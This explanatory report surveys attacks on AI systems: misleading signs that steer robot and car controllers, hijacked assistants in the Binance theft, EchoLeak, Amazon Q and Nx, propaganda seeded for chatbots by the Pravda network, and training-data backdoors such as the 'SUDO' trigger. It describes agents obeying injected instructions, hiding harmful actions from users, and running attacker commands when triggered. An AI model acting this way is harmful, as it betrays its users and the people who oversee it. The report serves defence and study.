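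Much of the difference must come from how the tests were set up. The CHAI team asked GPT-4o an open question about what the vehicle should do, so the sign did not have to override an explicit order. Chang and colleagues gave the model an order and checked whether the text could override it. When they added phrases that dismissed the original task, the success rate rose from 8% to 29%.

In their comparison of seven models, plain text misled GPT-5 0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.5% of the time. But GPT-5 also followed only 3.7% of the helpful warnings in the pictures. A robot that ignores all signs is safe from this attack but may drive into a closed road. The team also repeated CHAI's rooftop attack on a Qwen model, which chose the roof with people on it. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

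### How a sign differs from an adversarial patch

Unlike an adversarial patch, which looks like a meaningless pattern, a sign has words that a passer-by might read, realise what they are for, and take the sign down. Many signs would pass for ordinary notices, though, and an attacker can also use a language that few people nearby understand. In the CHAI experiments, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English all made the driving system turn left when it should have braked.

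However, changing the language can weaken the attack. Ling and colleagues found that Chinese text lowered the success rate from 95% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 98% to 19% on the older GPT-4 Turbo.

A sign also requires less knowledge of the model. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradient, and some notes work without any optimisation. For comparison, the CHAI paper tested a computed patch in a white-box attack on LLaVA in the landing task. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is rough because the paper tested its signs on other models.

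The evidence is clearer that faint noise transfers poorly between models. Chang and colleagues computed noise that controlled one Qwen model up to 94% of the time, but the same method succeeded at most 14% of the time on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Such noise exploits the weights of one model, while a sign exploits the ability to read, which all these models share. Results for signs still vary by model. One note that posed as a system update worked 86% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

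Like the patches in RAND's drone test, a sign fails when the camera can't resolve it. On the ground vehicle that Ling and colleagues used, success with GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, and was 12% when the camera saw the sign from 60 degrees to the side. A larger sign would work from further away, and a vehicle that drives towards a sign will eventually get a clear view of it.

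### Blocking the words without blinding the robot

The CHAI team proposed defences but didn't test any, while Samarakoon and colleagues tested three. A warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate call cut the rates to 4.1% and 2.9%. Software that found and covered all text in the image stopped every attack, but a robot with this defence can't read a medicine label or a shelf number.

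Having a robot obey only people it can identify might work in a private home, but Burbano and colleagues point out that a robot on a public street may have to follow instructions from strangers.

Chang and colleagues designed a defence meant to block misleading signs while still letting the model follow useful ones. It calls the model three times, first to list any text and symbols in the picture, then to judge whether they are a genuine warning or a distraction, and finally to write the plan. With this defence, misleading text succeeded at most 3.3% of the time on six of the seven models, and the models followed at least 90% of the helpful warnings. Three calls take longer than one, which matters in a moving car. An attacker can also try to write a sign that passes for a genuine warning, and the team acknowledged that official-sounding wording may get past the defence.

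*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes attacks that use plausible but false warnings to keep a robot stopped. They exploit the robot's caution, much as protesters did with traffic cones. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that gives a robot no order but makes it spend too long reasoning.

Some protection can come from components that don't process text. An emergency brake that responds only to distance could have stopped CHAI's robot car regardless of the sign, but it would not have stopped CloudTrack from following the wrong car. Researchers have proposed many other defences, but several of those listed in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) have been tested only in simulation.

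### How common these controllers are

There seems to be no public count of machines that language models control, but the models' abilities are improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in November, tested how well models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a destination, but none put all the laundry in the washing machine. General language models also hold the top two places in a robot-control index, ahead of systems built for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

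These rankings measure what the models can do, and are weak evidence of how many robots use them. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes models trained specifically on robot data as the general approach for robots that handle objects. Running GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot cost about $5 per episode and required adjustments for the model's slow responses. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. In that arrangement, as in CHAI's tests, the language model makes the high-level decisions that a malicious sign is meant to change.

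Models that combine vision, language and action are also coming to cars. Nvidia has released a family of them for driving, called Alpamayo, and Mercedes-Benz planned to use the technology on roads in early 2026, according to *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*. None of the sign experiments tested Alpamayo, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the success rates measured on older models may not apply to them.

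No one has publicly documented a case of someone maliciously using a printed sign to command a robot, car or drone, although attackers have used prompt injection against software agents. MotorBiscuit quotes Alvaro Cardenas, one of the leaders of the CHAI project, as saying that researchers should design defences "before those weaknesses are exploited". For now, an attacker would first have to find a machine that makes decisions using a model that can read, and may not be able to identify one by looking at it.

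## AI assistants turned against their owners in real intrusions

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Nine days earlier, they had used one of the company's own AI tools to get into two engineers' computers. A company's AI assistant is a more convenient target than a robot that reads signs, because it can often open its users' email, files and code, and an attacker can reach it from another country.

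The theft could be the largest in financial history, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November. The company calls this account preliminary and promises an independent review, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* ("Binance announces its first findings on the cyberattack"). It also withheld some technical details so that other attackers could not use them. Almost all public information about what happened inside Binance comes from the company, which has an interest in making the attack look difficult.

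### From a search advertisement to the wallets

The attack began in June with a malicious search advertisement. An engineer on Binance's wallet team, whom the company calls Engineer A, clicked it and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs (company account quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). He was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who he worked with.

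In September they approached Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone contacted Engineer B through a recruitment site, claiming to direct projects for a company that did not exist. To win his trust, a fictitious human resources officer shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos. He also had a video call with the supposed chief executive. The interviewers then asked him to download a coding test onto his work computer. When he set up the test, it ran hidden malware that his security software missed and that let the attackers send commands to the computer.

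On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineer A and another wallet developer, Engineer C. On Engineer A's new computer they found a token, a digital pass that let him deploy containers (software packages that run on servers). On 29 October, they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

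The thieves got into a system that could submit withdrawals, and apparently did not need to steal the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, Binance said it had found no evidence that any keys had leaked.

Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Other currencies followed, including bitcoin. Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers continued. The attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of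 the total, and the company had promised to cover its customers' losses.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Reuters that experts had warned for years that North Korean hackers and others use fake interviews, so the interviews fit the attribution but don't prove it.

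### What the AI tool contributed

In Binance's account, the AI tool appears in only one step, where it helped attackers who already controlled one engineer's computer to reach two more. Constantin opens the article by saying they used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets", which leaves out the nine days in between, the stolen token and the script.

The step still mattered because Engineer A had the token the attackers needed, and their first attempt on his computer had failed to get them any further. A person familiar with the theft told Reuters that only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to the wallets. But hackers have many other ways to move between computers, so the attackers might have reached Engineer A without the tool.

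Binance has not explained how the attackers used it. The company's phrase is "compromised internal AI tooling", which fits at least three explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the attackers would have done | Is it an attack on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had too much access | Used Engineer B's account to have the tool run something on a colleague's computer | Only if they had to trick the model |
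| Prompt injection | Left instructions in a file or message that the tool later read while working for a colleague | Yes |
| An ordinary software flaw | Broke into the server behind the tool and sent malware to its users | No, any shared program would have served |

Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls. A company would do this if the tool had had too much access, but it would also be a sensible precaution in the other two cases. Until Binance or its reviewers publish more, it is confirmed that the attackers used a victim's AI tool in the theft, but not that they used prompt injection.

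### Did the thieves need AI of their own?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the rest of the attack used a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He added that security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but much less time asking what hackers can do with the AI that companies install.

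Cybore makes a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial reason to talk about fake interviews. But his point about the AI tool doesn't help sell that product, and his main advice was not to rely on detection at all.

The published timeline supports him, since criminals used all the other techniques before language models existed. But it doesn't show that the thieves worked without AI. Binance's account would look the same if they had used a model to write the malware or invent the fake company's staff.

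24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as telling Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". The site presented this as blaming AI for the theft, but the quoted words are about hacking in general. Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026) reports that he told the Oxford Union much the same. Zhao may be right about the trend, but the company he founded has just lost $6.3 billion, so he also has a reason to stress how well equipped its attackers were.

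Lee Kwang-wook, a South Korean lawyer, argued in a column of 2 November that the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools, because they had broken into one of the best-defended exchanges in the world (Lee (이, 2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, "Record unauthorised withdrawal of 8.4 trillion won: was AI used?"). He acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this. Binance's report the next day weakened his argument, because it described a break-in that began with an advertisement and a job interview. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, predicted that AI would soon "turbocharge" such thefts, which is compatible with Segal's view of this case.

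Segal also called the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That is probably true if size is measured in money, but the question had already come up at least three times in 2025.

### Three incidents in 2025

| Incident | Entry point | What the assistant could reach | Damage | Attack or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (June) | An email from a stranger | The employee's email, documents and chats | None known | Research |
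| Amazon Q (July) | Malicious code in an official update | The developer's files and cloud account | None, according to Amazon | Attack, which the intruder called a protest |
| Nx (August) | Malicious versions of a popular programming tool | Files on the developer's computer | More than 2,000 stolen credentials, and private code made public | Criminal attack |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, documents and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker make Copilot leak information from those searches. The attacker emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter does not flag them. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents,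 follows the instructions, and writes some of the confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the text to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft had restricted which sites Copilot's answers could load images from, but the researchers found a permitted Microsoft service that would forward the request. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

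An intruder attacked Amazon Q, a coding assistant, through Amazon's own automated build system. The intruder exploited an access token with too many permissions and added code to the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. Developers had already installed the extension more than 900,000 times when Amazon published the code in an official update. The code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

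Amazon said a syntax error kept the code from running. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that they had made the code harmless on purpose, to expose Amazon's poor security. If Amazon is right about the error, the intruder's mistake or choice, not a safeguard, protected its customers.

Programmers download Nx, a free tool for building large projects, millions of times a week. Its developers used an automated process that ran whenever someone proposed a change to the code, and a flaw in that process let attackers hide a command in the proposal's title. The attackers used this flaw to steal the credential for publishing new versions of Nx. They then published malicious versions, which were available for just over five hours.

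Anyone who installed one of them also ran a script that looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the script found Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini or Amazon Q on the computer, it started the assistant with its permission requests switched off and told it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then published what it had collected on the victim's account at GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets. In a second wave, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make thousands of private code collections public.

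The assistants were useful to the Nx attackers but not essential. An ordinary script can search a disk for keys, and theirs collected many of the stolen secrets that way. Using an assistant let the attackers describe the search in plain language, which may be harder for security software to detect than search code. It also made the attack less predictable, because some assistants refused.

### Why an assistant can be turned

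In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant's ability to access private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. Copilot could do all three, and EchoLeak depended on each. Without access to private data, there would have been nothing to steal. The attacker could not have reached Copilot if it had not read mail from outside, and the confidential text would have stayed in the employee's window if Copilot's answers could not load images.

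Willison's list covers theft, but an assistant that can delete files or make payments can also do damage without sending anything out, which is why the instruction in Amazon Q was dangerous. In Amazon Q and Nx, a program already running on the developer's computer would have passed the instruction to the assistant, whereas in EchoLeak it arrived in a stranger's email. The assistant had no easy way to tell whether an instruction came from that program or from the developer.

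Security engineers knew of this weakness long before language models. They call it the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions acts for someone who doesn't have them. The usual checks fail because they only look at who is asking. In EchoLeak, Copilot opened documents that the employee was allowed to see, while answering the employee's question. Lee concludes that a company has to check whether it has allowed the task, as well as who is logged in.

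### How often the attacks work

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the assistant is doing. Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in its system card, the safety report released with the model in February 2026. In one coding environment, no attack succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

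If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. The attackers needed up to 200 attempts to reach that rate, so the attempts were clearly not independent. Some tasks in the test must have been easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed. A persistent attacker therefore gains less from repeated attempts on one well-protected task than the single-attempt rate suggests, and may do better by looking for an easier one.

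An independent comparison gives lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated computers. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal this to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

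A 0.5% success rate is still dangerous because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If 10,000 assistants read it and each has a 0.5% chance of following its instructions, the attacker hijacks 50 on average. But assistants that run the same model tend to fail together, so one email might hijack almost none of them and another might hijack thousands.

Both sets of figures come from artificial tasks given to models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They show how much the setting matters better than they show the risk an office faces in December 2026.

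### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Many products try to detect malicious instructions before the model reads them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Filters still stop careless attackers, but no known method prevents prompt injection entirely, so a company also has to plan for the assistant following a malicious instruction.

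The simplest defence is to give the assistant less access. Lee recommends separating permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need the full customer list or a way to send files to any address. He wants the surrounding system to enforce these limits, because an instruction to ignore outside instructions is only more text for the model to process. He also recommends keeping a record of what the assistant read and did, and having a switch that cuts it off immediately.

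Meta turned a similar idea into a rule of thumb in October 2025. An agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: handling untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. Copilot, as it worked at the time of EchoLeak, would have broken this rule. The rule would also prohibit much of what people want from an assistant, such as answering their email unsupervised.

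*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a two-model system designed to keep all three abilities while controlling how they combine. If a user asks it to find an invoice in the inbox and forward it to the accountant, the first model receives only this request. It writes a short program to search the inbox, pick out the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the email. The second model reads the emails and picks out the invoice, but cannot use any tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the program.

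CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before every action, so a rule can forbid sending a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email. With these guarantees, it completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL doesn't protect against false content, so it may still forward a criminal's forged invoice to the accountant.

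Asking the user to approve each risky action is a common safeguard, but people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests. An alternative is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the assistant can work freely but reach only certain files and websites. In Anthropic's own use, a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%.

None of these measures would have helped much against the Nx attackers, who turned off the permission requests. Malware that runs with a programmer's own permissions can read the programmer's files whether or not an assistant is installed. The measures may not have helped Binance much either, depending on which explanation of the tool's role is correct. Tighter limits on the tool could have confined the attackers to Engineer B's computer for longer, but the attackers would still have had his account and at least nine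 days to look for another route.

For the earlier step, Segal advises programmers to run code from strangers on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, and never on a work laptop. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that companies need tighter control over what employees can download and run, though he conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work.

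Segal also pointed out that an engineer who suspects an interview is fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they looked for another job on a company computer. He had no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a suspicious interview.

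## Planting false material for chatbots to learn and repeat

Someone who wants a chatbot to spread a falsehood can publish it on the web, where the chatbot may find it in a live search or a developer may collect it as training data. This doesn't require hijacking the chatbot with hidden instructions. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network publishes a huge amount of propaganda, but researchers disagree about how much of it ends up in chatbots' answers, and why.

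### A news network with almost no readers

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network launched in April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since spread to 49 countries and dozens of languages. Its sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, including 207 claims that NewsGuard calls provably false. Viginum, the French government agency that first identified the network in February 2024, found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it.

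The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It extrapolated from a sample of sites that together averaged 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The sample left out some of the most active sites, so the true number is probably higher.

Few people seem to read this material. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million monthly visits. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the real audience was probably AI, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). NewsGuard also pointed to a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda there. He told Russian officials that by pushing Russian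 narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

This is weak evidence of what the network's operators want. Automated republishing costs little, so they could keep unpopular sites running for other reasons. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The network also uses tricks to rank higher in search results, which would attract people as well as chatbots. Dougan's talk shows that a propagandist had the idea, but NewsGuard names him only as a source of some of the network's claims. If the operators were trying to reach people and chatbots picked up the articles by accident, the network would not be an attack on AI systems.

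The Pravda network's articles can also reach people and chatbots through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to posts.

### Two audits in the spring of 2025

On 6 March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked every chatbot about each one in three ways. On 22 April, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) 13 questions. They repeated each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

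| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits disagree much more about how often chatbots repeated falsehoods than about how often they linked to the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers (34%) repeated a false claim. More than 95 of these had no Pravda link, because only 56 answers in the audit had one and not all of those repeated the claim. Some of the answers without a link may still have drawn on Pravda articles, since two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

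### How the questions shape the answer

NewsGuard asked about each claim once neutrally, once as if it were true, and once while posing as someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of these last prompts included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Two-thirds of the prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues used only neutral questions and asked for a yes or no answer first.

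NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Six of them repeated the claim as fact, but the network had never been available in Ukraine.

In an invented example, a chatbot repeats a false claim 5% of the time when the question is neutral, 30% when the question assumes the claim is true, and 65% when the user is trying to get misinformation. The chatbot could score about 33%, the average of the three rates, in an audit like NewsGuard's and 5% in one that asked only neutral questions.

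Wording can't explain the whole difference, though. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. NewsGuard also scored answers more strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. By April, a chatbot that searched the web might also have found NewsGuard's article, which debunked several of the claims.

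The subject of the question also mattered. Alyukov and colleagues included three questions on well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links came from questions about obscure claims. Copilot gave 28 of them, linking to the network in 35% of its answers to those questions, while ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to it. The overall figure of 8% therefore describes none of the chatbots well, and a different mix of questions would have changed it.

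Neither audit used a sample of the questions people actually ask, so neither rate measures how often ordinary users see this material. The companies have also replaced the models since. In an informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. Two questions are too few to show that the problem has gone away.

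### Gaps that propaganda can fill

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Serious newspapers have probably never mentioned a made-up laboratory in Armenia, for example, so a chatbot asked about it may find only the sites that invented or repeated the story. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links on all kinds of topics, not just obscure ones.

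The pattern fits their explanation, but their test design made that pattern likely. They wrote five of the questions to match claims they had found only in Pravda stories, so a chatbot searching for those claims had few other pages to find.

A network that deliberately floods the web by republishing millions of articles will also fill many data voids, whether or not its operators choose them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, identifies these voids as a possible target of hostile states. Lawfare describes how a false story that has spread across fringe sites can end up in AI summaries. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that this one does so, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

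### Live search or training

A false claim that a chatbot learns in training becomes part of the model's weights, and the developer can't simply delete it. In a live search, the chatbot fetches web pages after the user asks a question, and the model reads them along with the question. The developer can stop using a bad site at once. Planting a false page for a live search to find is an input attack, because the model itself doesn't change. It resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the page gives the model a false claim instead of an instruction.

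The evidence suggests that chatbots found the Pravda network's articles through live search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Two weeks is far too short for a developer to collect the article, train a model on it and release the model.

Neither audit tested whether the network's articles influenced chatbots through training, which would require comparing models trained with and without those articles. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues without ever linking to a Pravda site. It may have learned those claims in training, but it could also have found them on other sites or made them up.

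There is better evidence that state media in general influence models through training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this effect. In two of them, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models can complete phrases from state media even more often than the models of that time.

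*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles taken from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of training text. The articles had passed the collections' quality filters. But state media also publish for human readers, so their influence on a model doesn't show that anyone tried to manipulate it.

The Pravda network would probably make up a very small part of such a collection. If all 3.6 million of its articles from 2024 were in English, averaged 500 tokens and survived filtering, they would contain 1.8 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 15 trillion in the English FineWeb. The network's share could be larger in a language with little text on the web.

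### The price of a share in a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could get chosen material into a training set. The researchers studied ten image datasets. Each was a list of web addresses with captions or names, and users had to download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one of those domains could put different pictures there.

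For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million images in the LAION-400M dataset, or about 41,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%.

Even a much smaller share could be enough. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, an attack with 1,000 pictures made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

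The team also bought a few of the expired domains but served no pictures from them. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. The team looked for signs that somebody else had already tried the attack but found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The $60 attack does not work on a chatbot's training text. Developers take much of that text from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of web pages. Changing a page after it has been copied has no effect, so an attacker has to plant the false material beforehand. Carlini and colleagues showed that this was possible with Wikipedia, even though its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia copies its articles on a predictable schedule, so a well-timed false edit could remain in the copy after an editor had removed it from the site.

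### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned text a language model needs to learn a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, appeared.

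A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives these shares of poisoned text:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

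The result does not show that an attacker can plant harmful behaviour in a finished chatbot. The team chose gibberish partly because it could measure the effect immediately after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules.

A finished chatbot has also gone through post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

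The researchers did plant a harmful backdoor in models that had already finished pretraining, which made the models comply with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But an attacker would need access to the data for this later stage of training, which developers usually collect privately.

The researchers also put the 250 documents into the training data themselves. An outsider would need the developer to collect the documents and not filter them out. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

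### Getting past the filters

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comment section of a web page would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted their text into saved copies. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters of one public dataset. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

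$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comments, however, and if the attacker skipped them, about 6,300 successful comments would be enough. This assumes that the sites leave the comments up and that Common Crawl copies the pages. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not create a backdoor.

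Graf and colleagues then tested whether poisoning could give a model a general preference that needs no trigger, which is closer to propaganda. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.01% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the chosen company 18.7 percentage points more often than an unpoisoned model did. After instruction training on clean data, the difference fell to 3.3 points.

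The poisoned share in that test was about the same as the generous estimate above for the Pravda network. If large models behave the same way, the network's articles would do little to change a finished chatbot's general opinions. An obscure false claim might last longer than a preference between two famous companies, because the training data would contain less text that contradicts it.

### A harmful backdoor that survived

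Souly and colleagues had left open whether a harmful backdoor could survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pretraining data, and turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

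The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The 4-billion-parameter agent gave the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path in the user's request. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters in other text that the agent read. These rates are high partly because the team gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as a success if any try produced the malicious command. Without the trigger, the agents almost never gave the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

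A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string worked for 1.4% of requests, again with 32 tries at each. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough for gibberish. Planting the harmful action in a finished agent was therefore much harder than planting gibberish in a model that had only been pretrained.

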